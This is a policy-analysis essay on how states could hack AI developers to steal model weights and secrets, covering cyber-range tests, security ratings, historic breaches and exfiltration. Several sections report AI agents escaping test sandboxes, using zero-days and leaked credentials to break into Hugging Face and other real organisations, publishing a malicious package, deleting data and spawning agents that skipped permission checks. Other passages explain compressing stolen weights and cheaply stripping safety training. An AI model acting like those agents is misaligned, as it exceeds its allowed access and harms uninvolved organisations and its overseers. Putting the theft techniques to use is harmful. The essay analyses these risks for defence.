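AISI's best-known simulation, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate zones. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could break in.

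The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also finished in three of ten. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six times. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners received this later version too. So a developer can make a model considerably better at hacking without announcing a new one.

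Open-weight models did worse. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Better software for directing the model might help with planning, and a capable state service could write that software itself.

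At advertised prices, a full-length attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $1,000 budget of OC1, RAND's lowest attacker grade, would cover 11 attempts with Opus or about 840 with DeepSeek.

Low prices let an attacker make up for a model's unreliability by trying again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, as GPT-5.5's did on The Last Ones, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. The model can start afresh each time in a simulation, but a real company might notice the first failed attempt and fix the weakness before the second.

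### AISLE's objection

AISLE, an AI security firm, argued in April 2026 that weaker models could already do much of what made Mythos Preview seem dangerous. Its researchers took several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised, some of them decades old, and showed the relevant code to openly available models. The models could detect the flaws, according to *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026). If AISLE is right, restricting Mythos Preview does little to keep this ability from states, which can freely download the other models.

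The comparison favoured the smaller models because AISLE already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws, while Anthropic appears to have given Mythos Preview whole programs to search. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan said the hard part was finding a weak point among millions of lines and then proving that an attack on it works. Human programmers have missed some flaws for decades, which is good evidence for his view.

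AISLE's supporters can answer that an attacker could split a large program into pieces and give each one to a small model, but this could produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a program's 10,000 pieces contain a serious flaw, and the model flags nine of those ten but also 5 per cent of the sound pieces. The attacker would have to check about 500 false alarms to find nine real flaws. Testing a model only on code known to be faulty is therefore not enough, because it also matters how often the model flags sound code.

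Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thinks smaller models may achieve results comparable to Mythos Preview's, but only with more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools. AISLE's objection is therefore stronger when applied to states with experienced hackers, who have these advantages, than to amateurs, who lack them.

AISI's measurements suggest how long any advantage from restricting a model might last. On its puzzles and simulated networks, the leading open-weight models performed like restricted models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. These open-weight models weren't small, and AISI warned that they might take longer to match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On this evidence, AISLE is right that the ability to find flaws is no longer rare, but it hasn't shown that freely available models could match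 Mythos Preview from the first search to the finished attack.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, to look for the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. Both ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, without the filters that normally block hacking.

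OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving notes for one another in a service that supplies software packages, and some get onto the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff find the compromise and take the service offline; hacking tests resume two days later |
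| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again through another unknown flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

At Hugging Face, the agents used flaws in the company's systems together with login details that users had accidentally published. They ran their own commands on 41 live servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. They went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, they seem to have found the flaws without first seeing source code, which most tests of flaw-finding provide. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised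 credentials on other platforms* reports that they also used login details on four other platforms.

Agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems, where on 19 July they took control of a group of cloud machines and gained access to the service that stores passwords and keys. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected, and its list of what the agents reached in its own systems doesn't include model weights.

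The agents began inside OpenAI's network, so the incident is evidence about what could happen after a hacker or an insider gained a foothold, not about how hard it would be for an outsider to get in. OpenAI relied on software to keep the agents off the internet, and they used zero-days to defeat it. RAND had called for hardware to enforce limits on outgoing data from SL4 upwards because software can be defeated this way.

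OpenAI's slow reaction matters as much as the technical failure. Its monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who saw it did not understand it. OpenAI researchers later told a security conference that their models had breached the company's own systems weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Staff might have made the same mistake with an intruder whose activity looked like a routine AI test.

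The security researcher Thomas Ptacek said, in a comment quoted by Willison, that an open-weight model from 2025 could have done the same with purpose-built hacking software, and that people were surprised only because they had expected OpenAI's isolation to be better. He is right about the isolation, which allowed a connection the agents could abuse. But the agents also broke into Hugging Face's live systems, which were separate.

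The evidence for the claim about 2025 models is mixed. Anthropic found in June 2025 that general-purpose models could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines if researchers gave them a special toolkit. But even the best open-weight model of mid-2026 got stuck well before the end of AISI's simulations, although AISI used fairly simple software to direct it.

The Decoder reports that the two OpenAI researchers expect malicious actors to use such teams of agents deliberately in the near future. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* also predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face completed its investigation by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company and avoided the safeguards that had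 hindered its investigators.

### Anthropic's incidents

The OpenAI incident prompted other companies to check their records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to outside organisations in three incidents. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which told the models they had no internet access but had left the connection open by mistake.

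In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

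A single agent carried out each attack, running for about 10 to 34 hours with no person directing it. Two of the first three victims hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). This is useful evidence because the victims were real organisations with whatever defences they normally had. But it doesn't give a success rate, because Anthropic searched for break-ins, and its count doesn't show how many other real systems the models attacked without getting in.

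Anthropic later built a simulation of the Python case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures measure how often a model crosses a boundary without being told to. A state hacker would tell the model to cross it, so the newer models' lower rate offers little protection once the safeguards are gone.

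### Using Claude against OpenAI

In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security firm, disclosed that they had used Claude to break into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers in India carried out the attack. The researchers were looking for flaws to report, and OpenAI responded promptly and paid them.

The AI security experts got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, which gave them important information about where the company stored and managed its source code. They also entered an OpenAI discussion forum. They said they reached OpenAI's code repositories less than 72 hours after the first discovery, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. The public accounts don't establish how much code they could have copied, and nobody has reported that they reached model weights.

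According to Collins (2026), in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, the researchers had struggled to exploit the flaw with Claude Opus 4.8, and the release of Opus 5 made the difference. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, since the model changed while the team and the target stayed the same. But the researchers may also have learned from their first attempts, which could explain part of their later success.

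Three people working for three days is much less labour than RAND assumes for its OC3 grade. But they were security professionals, and the 72 hours may not include preparation. They also stopped and reported what they had found. A hostile intelligence service would have continued, and OpenAI might then have detected it. The case is good evidence that a small team with a commercial model could access an AI company's employee accounts, where algorithmic secrets are more exposed than weights.

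### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, no security products and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real security team can disconnect machines and change passwords during an attack. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents two days after they entered its live systems, but by then the agents had taken code and credentials.

The tests also reward speed over secrecy. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face made about 17,600 recorded actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. State groups often stay in a network for years, which requires doing very little for long periods and adapting when the victim changes its systems. AISI's longest simulated attack represents 20 hours of expert work. A state could slow its agents down, but these tests can't show whether a model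 would stay hidden and keep working toward its goal for months.

The simulations and software tests cover at most the four families of ordinary computer intrusion in RAND's catalogue of ways to steal AI. They don't measure whether AI could help a state recruit an employee, get an agent through a job interview or bribe a supplier. Even if its models scored well, a state would still depend on its own officers for these routes and for physical tasks such as carrying a recording device into a conference room.

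The tests also underestimate the danger because most measure a model working alone, while a state would combine it with skilled people. The security firm OpenAnalysis recovered logs from an attacker who had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to compromise at least 14 companies. The attacker set broad goals and Claude filled in most of the technical steps, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*. An experienced person can supply an idea when the model gets stuck, which could have been enough to get GLM-5.2 past the step where it stalled.

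Better tests could close some of these gaps. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should show how much the models' success depends on the absence of such defences.

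## Assessments of how well AI companies are protected

A state's chances of hacking an AI developer also depend on the developer's defences, which outsiders have seldom been able to inspect. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements and from past break-ins at companies with similar systems.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, which should stop criminal groups but not the leading state-sponsored ones (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal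 systems.

It isn't publicly known what RAND relied on instead, and Reuters could not verify the Financial Times' account. An outside reviewer can read a company's policies and talk to people who have worked there, but can't check whether a control works or how many employees are exempt from it.

Anthropic's objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low, because a reviewer without access can miss weaknesses as well as defences. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities that an outsider would probably have missed. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on the company's document.

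Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at" SL3. It is unclear whether she reached that view independently of RAND.

Older assessments were also unfavourable. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others and found very weak protection against espionage at some leading developers. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most developers at level 2 to 3, while the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. Differences between these assessments may reflect better defences or different evidence, so they don't establish a trend.

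Developers also learn about their weaknesses by paying outsiders to attack them. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that Hacktron broke into OpenAI as part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes find individual flaws but can't show how many remain.

RAND's scale rates only the protection of weights, not of other secrets a company may hold. Two days before the Financial Times article, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and government secrets. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that American officials revealed OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Such a discovery, like a list of zero-days, would be small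 enough to email.

### What the companies say themselves

Anthropic doesn't claim to withstand an attack by a leading state service, so whether it is at SL3 or just below matters little against such an attacker. The company protects its strongest models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which differs from RAND's SL3 but is meant to stop similar attackers.

The table follows Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which the company published when it first applied the standard.

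| ASL-3 should protect the weights from | ASL-3 does not cover |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders recruited by a state |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Insiders who have such access or can request it |

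Anthropic's reason for leaving out state attackers has changed to a much less reassuring one. Its 2025 policy excluded them because testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". On that reasoning, a state that stole the weights would gain little, so the company could accept the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, said instead that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than the company had yet achieved. In August, Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop them.

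Anthropic also has a model, "Model 2", that is stronger than any it had released by August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees use it heavily for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to release it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions and argues that a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from copying its answers through a public service, but it doesn't protect the model from a hacker already inside the company's network.

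According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), in late November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. The company said it might wait longer if its "safety and security progress" fell short by January. A finished model is as exposed to theft during a delay as it would be after release, unless the company uses the time to protect the weights better.

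In August Anthropic gave several reasons why protecting weights would become harder. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than its defences. If account checks and measures against distillation make it harder to misuse a model from outside, more states may also decide that stealing the weights is worth the effort.

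Anthropic lists ten main controls on its weights, but in the August report it blacked out caveats to six of them and didn't identify which six. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but it also means readers can't tell whether the exceptions are minor or serious.

One such exception involved an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions, and an intruder using that employee's account would have had good reason to avoid such obvious damage. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover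 all employees or all use of sensitive machines.

Other developers have published less about their defences against theft. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI aims to keep its models from "a motivated non-state actor", a goal that also leaves out states. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND levels from 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model is, but doesn't give the level of Google's current defences. In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to prevent theft of its most dangerous models only as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework describes general controls, such as restricted access and monitoring, without claiming a RAND level. In November 2026, OpenAI called the protection of its technology "a matter of national importance", according to Constantin.

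It is therefore impossible to rank these companies from their own publications. Anthropic looks worse than some competitors partly because it has disclosed more.

### Whether cloud employees count as insiders

Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. A forum dispute over this arrangement was about what the ASL-3 standard promises. A critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The standard was supposed to stop corporate espionage teams, but the critic thought many people at the cloud companies could reach the machines that run Claude. The cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so some of their managers might have a motive to steal Anthropic's.

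Anthropic staff replied that ASL-3 also applied in the partners' data centres and that the company had made no exceptions for them. Anthropic's 2025 publication partly supports this answer by stating that partners must have equivalent controls, including approval of code changes by several people, records of who did what, protection against insiders, and tests by hired hackers. It does not explain how Anthropic checks that partners comply.

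The disagreement then depended on who counts as an insider. Anthropic distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill, so a careless technician who can request an hour on a machine that processes weights is sophisticated, and a trained spy in the marketing department is basic. If cloud employees with access also count as sophisticated insiders, the standard doesn't cover them. The critic objected that the standard left out hundreds of people with both opportunity and motive, many of them outside Anthropic, and that a reader of the policy would not have guessed this.

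The critic has a good point about the wording. The policy defines insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", so a reader would naturally assume that a Google or Amazon technician was an outsider. Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard only in May 2025, the month it launched the first model under ASL-3. However, the forum dispute doesn't show that anybody at a cloud company has misused their access or could copy usable weights without detection.

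Anthropic's reading makes its standard consistent, but much narrower than its promise to be "highly protected against most attackers" suggests. Most attackers are criminals and amateurs, and security that meets the standard may well stop them. But a state can recruit one of the few people the standard doesn't cover, and each additional cloud partner gives the state more people to choose from.

### State break-ins at comparable companies

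Google and Microsoft have spent heavily on security for many years, and state hackers have still broken into both. Like AI developers, they keep valuable information in large cloud systems that thousands of employees use. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had less in common with an AI developer, but it also relied on an outside supplier and on approval by several people.

| Break-in | Hackers | What they took | Defence that failed |
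|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, Google, 2009 | Based in China | Intellectual property, reportedly including source code | An employee's web browser, then trust within the internal network |
| Storm-0558, Microsoft, 2023 | Linked to China | Email from 22 organisations | Protection of a key that proved users' identities |
| Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Executives' email and some source code | An old test account protected only by a password |
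| Bybit, 2025 | North Korea | About $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency | A supplier's website and Bybit's approval process |

Operation Aurora reportedly began when a Google employee in China clicked a link in a chat message. The link led to a website that used a zero-day in Internet Explorer to take over the employee's computer. The hackers then reached the computers of software developers in California and copied code, according to a 2010 account in The New York Times. Google had trusted computers largely because they were on its internal network. In response to the attack, it redesigned its systems to check the user and the device at every request.

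AI developers have adopted much of this design. Anthropic allows only approved devices to log in to systems that hold weights, and separates more sensitive systems from less sensitive ones. Aurora remains a closer parallel for algorithmic secrets, because hundreds of researchers need to read the training code and a developer can't put all of it behind an interface that returns only answers.

Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to break into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. When a user logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and other parts of the service accept any token with a valid signature. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired, and they used it to sign tokens for other people's accounts. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw led Microsoft's business email to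 accept it too. The US State Department discovered the break-in from detailed logs for which it had paid extra. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, concluded that the intrusion was preventable. At that time, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

This case applies directly to weights stored in a cloud, where a similar system decides which people and programs may open the files. A forged identity could bypass several controls at once, including two-person approval if the second person's approval depends on the same system. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping the key that decrypts the weights in separate hardware. Limits on outgoing data would also still work, because the attacker would still have to move a large file.

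Midnight Blizzard, which Anthropic's GTG-20006 resembles, got into Microsoft in November 2023 by trying common passwords against a few accounts. One was an old test account that didn't require a second proof of identity. That account gave the hackers control of a forgotten test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems. Microsoft detected them about seven weeks later, and they then used information from employees' email to reach some of its source code.

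Anthropic requires staff to log in with physical security keys, which would have stopped the password guessing. But Microsoft also had a stronger login method and hadn't applied it to that account. A fast-growing AI company creates many test systems, and some may keep permissions that nobody remembers granting. In 2025 Anthropic put "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" first on its list of remaining security work, which suggests it knew about this danger.

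The Bybit theft is the most troubling case for companies that rely on two-person approval. North Korean hackers compromised the laptop of a developer at Safe, which supplied the software that Bybit used to approve transfers. They then changed Safe's website so that Bybit's staff saw what looked like a routine transfer. Several people approved it, but the transaction they signed gave the hackers control of the funds. The FBI attributed the theft to the group that Microsoft calls Jade Sleet.

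A state could use the method that worked against Bybit on an AI developer by disguising a request to copy weights as routine maintenance. Approvers could catch this only if a separate, trusted device showed them which files would move and where. Copying weights would take longer than stealing cryptocurrency, which changes hands in a single transaction. But the Bybit theft shows that North Korea, which probably can't build a frontier model, can defeat a wealthy company's approval process by attacking its supplier.

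### What stronger defences cost

The cheapest protection is to let fewer people access the weights. In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Anthropic requires employees who need access to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

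Requiring a second person's approval slows research, because engineers need to move and modify weights and safety researchers often need to examine them directly. If requests come too often, the second person may also stop reading them carefully. Fewer requests would make each one easier to check, which is another reason to give researchers tools that work on a model without exposing its files.

Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and experimental. It said it expected eventually to make them low enough that a thief who had broken through most other defences would still struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected. Setting the limits had already forced the company to find out where data was leaving its systems. Anthropic has not published the limits, so outsiders can't check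 whether they are strict enough for SL3.

The difficult exceptions to the limit come from the developer's own business. A company that serves its model from several clouds has to copy the full weights to each one every time it releases a new version. It needs a fast, authorised route for these transfers, and a thief who gained control of it could avoid the limit. Delivering the weights on encrypted drives would remove the need for the route but would take longer and require guards.

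Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running. A company can encrypt weights while they are stored or moving, but chips must decrypt them to run the model, and a cloud administrator with enough control over the machine might then be able to read them. Chips with confidential computing keep the decrypted data in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. Before the model starts, the chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. A separate server releases the decryption key only if that record matches a list of approved software.

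This would answer part of the forum critic's objection, because a partner's administrators could run a model without being able to read its weights. It slows the model somewhat and takes a good deal of engineering, and a developer still has to trust the chip's maker and the approved software. It also protects less well against people who can touch the hardware. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, but a spy working in a data centre might have that, so locks, cameras and searches are still necessary.

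Developers are also trying to make it harder for spies to recruit their staff or infiltrate their companies. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching for risks among its own staff. At Meta, most employees can't enter the building where its most advanced AI team works, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

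People who have worked against foreign intelligence services should know how those services approach employees. But OpenAI had employed Mahairas for more than a year when somebody planted the recorder in its conference room.

Vetting examines a person's past, but a state may recruit them after they join. It also takes time. A company that rejected applicants because of their nationality would risk breaking discrimination law and losing researchers to competitors. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, including in China. Restricting access by job, regardless of who holds it, avoids many of these problems.

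Isolated networks offer the strongest protection and cause the most disruption. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on machines with no outside connection. A company could train a model on such machines, but it couldn't use them to serve ordinary customers over the internet. Isolation can also make misuse harder for the developer to see. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for American national security work, runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret information, and every user needs a security clearance and must work from an approved network. In February 2026 Anthropic said it did not monitor how they used the model.

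Much of the expense is staff. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security, and in May 2025, 5.2 per cent did. It had added more than 100 controls to reach a standard that does not cover the most capable attackers. Stopping those attackers would cost much more, and Mehta reports that Rosen thinks the necessary isolation, supplier checks and restrictions on staff could slow the development of new models.

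### SL5 and the role of government

No company has publicly shown that it meets SL5, although work on the design has advanced. RAND has a plan for secure data centres, and the SL5 Task Force has been working with security specialists and people from AI companies on what the level would require in practice. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. A developer can't buy the missing parts when a dangerous model is ready, so it would have to start years earlier, before it knew exactly what it needed to protect.

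Some of the help that developers lack may be available only from governments. Rosen wants the American government to give developers specialised security expertise and classified assessments of the threats they face. The assessments would help because an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has a particular zero-day when the threatened company doesn't. The agency might still withhold the information to protect its source or because it uses the same flaw itself.

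Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more and should "frankly be required" to. She argues that their spending on security is out of proportion to the dangers they describe. There is also an economic reason to require more. A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, and if a state used the stolen model for an attack, people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. But the developer would pay the full bill for stronger security, and could lose ground to competitors if the work caused delays. A company that wanted to spend more might therefore hold back unless its rivals had to do the same.

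Current law mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of protection. In its June 2026 proposal for federal rules, Anthropic (2026) suggested that developers publish a safety framework and regular risk reports, but acknowledged that transparency alone is not enough. Its own August report shows both the value and the limits of disclosure, since the public learned that Anthropic couldn't stop leading state attackers but not how close it was to being able to stop them.

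A legal duty to reach SL5 would be hard to justify while experts disagree about whether anyone can reach it. It could also force developers to spend heavily on controls that turn out not to work. Governments are not reliably secure themselves. In 2015 the American government revealed that hackers had stolen background records on about 21.5 million people from the agency that handled security clearances. Officials linked the hackers to China. Closer government involvement might also give officials influence over which models a company builds and who may use them.

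A duty to accept independent inspection is easier to defend. Inspectors with access to the systems could test whether the controls work, examine the exceptions and check the cloud partners. They could publish only the security level a company has reached and report weaknesses to the company in private. That would answer Anthropic's objection to RAND's assessment, and the same rules could apply to developers that have disclosed much less.

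## How stolen assets could be turned into AI capability

Some stolen assets can be used immediately, while others are of little use without chips and researchers. A country with skilled hackers but few chips would therefore gain far more from some thefts than from others. The table gives rough estimates.

| Asset | What else the thief needs | When it pays off | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
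| Model weights | Chips to run the model, and engineers | Days or weeks after the copy is complete | Months, until free models catch up |
| Algorithmic secrets | Compute, data and researchers | Months | Weeks to years |
| Hijacked compute | Software to run, and a way to hide it | At once | Until the owner notices |
| Accounts and keys | Almost nothing | At once | Until the developer closes them |
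| Unpublished discoveries | Specialists who can apply them | Days to months | Until others fix the weakness, or longer for recorded data |

### Copying and running the weights

Stolen model weights give a thief the most AI capability for the least further work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights may also reveal some of the methods used to make them. But the thief first has to move a very large file, and then needs enough chips to hold the model in memory.

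A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, would be a 1-terabyte file. Copying it would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or about 1,000 days if the developer capped outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Moonshot's model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would nearly triple these times.

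Caps may protect less than this suggests, because a thief can compress the weights before sending them. The thief can compress them further than usual, because the copy doesn't need to run well until it has been repaired with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair, which took about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was down by only 1.6 per cent. They suggest that a much larger model might remain usable at 0.1 bits per parameter.

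The next table applies both figures to the illustrative model. For comparison, the last column uses the limit that RAND suggests for SL3.

| File sent | At 10 megabytes a second | At 1 gigabyte a day | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 1,000 days | 285 years |
| 1.15 bits per parameter, 144 gigabytes | 4 hours | 144 days | 41 years |
| 0.1 bits per parameter, 12.5 gigabytes | 21 minutes | 12.5 days | 3.6 years |

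The bottom row is speculative. It relies on how closely a large model's compressed numbers matched the originals, which doesn't show that the model would still work after repair. A model of 7 billion parameters, which got much less repair training, scored 48.5 per cent on the knowledge test at 1.52 bits per parameter, against roughly 70 per cent for the original. Even if the bottom row is right, compression defeats only a loose cap, because a strict one would still delay the thief for years.

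A slow theft also gives the developer more time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance of detection, p, so a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1 per cent, a 144-day theft has about a 24 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and a 1,000-day theft has almost none. In practice p would be higher for faster transfers, which are easier to spot, so the formula probably overstates the chance that a quick theft goes unnoticed.

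Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark to the other defences they tested. It is a hidden mark in the weights that takes few resources to add and is fairly hard to remove. It could help a developer prove where a copy came from, but only if the developer can examine that copy, so a state that kept the model in a secure building could ignore the watermark.

Running one copy takes little hardware. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can just hold 1 terabyte, and four of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, would hold it with more room to spare. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Four would cost about $250,000 a year, which all the states in question could afford. One loaded copy can also handle many requests at once. But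 a thousand copies would need 13,000 of the 80-gigabyte chips, and few governments could get that many without anyone noticing.

### Why safeguards don't survive a theft

A stolen copy of a model runs without the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring, because these work outside the model. It still has the refusals the developer trained into it, but a thief can remove those cheaply.

In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 models using a single chip. This took one minute for the 8-billion-parameter version and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version. A frontier model would need more chips and time, but still a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. Developers also keep versions of their models without refusals for testing, and a thief who stole one of those could skip this step.

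OpenAI assumed that users would remove the refusals from its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The model remained weaker than o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service, so the company could argue that the release added little danger. That argument wouldn't apply to the theft of a frontier model, because no stronger model would be in public use.

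A developer can make protection more durable by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) did this with biology. Its models withstood training on up to 300 million tokens of text meant to teach them the missing knowledge, far more than models with only trained refusals. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, and a state has its own specialists and libraries that could supply it. The approach also seems harder to apply to hacking, which depends on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful to customers.

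### Algorithmic secrets

Stolen methods can improve every model a thief trains afterwards, though they don't provide a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings and helped turn language models into useful chatbots. A rival that had stolen this technique before publication could have used it on successive generations of models. For a country that can train large models, stolen methods may be worth more than any single set of weights.

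A country that can't train frontier models gains much less from stolen training methods. Suppose a stolen method makes training three times as efficient. A company with 100,000 chips gets the equivalent of 300,000, while a ministry with 500 chips gets the equivalent of 1,500, far too few to train a frontier model. The ministry would also need the data and the engineers, and much of the engineers' skill comes from having trained large models before.

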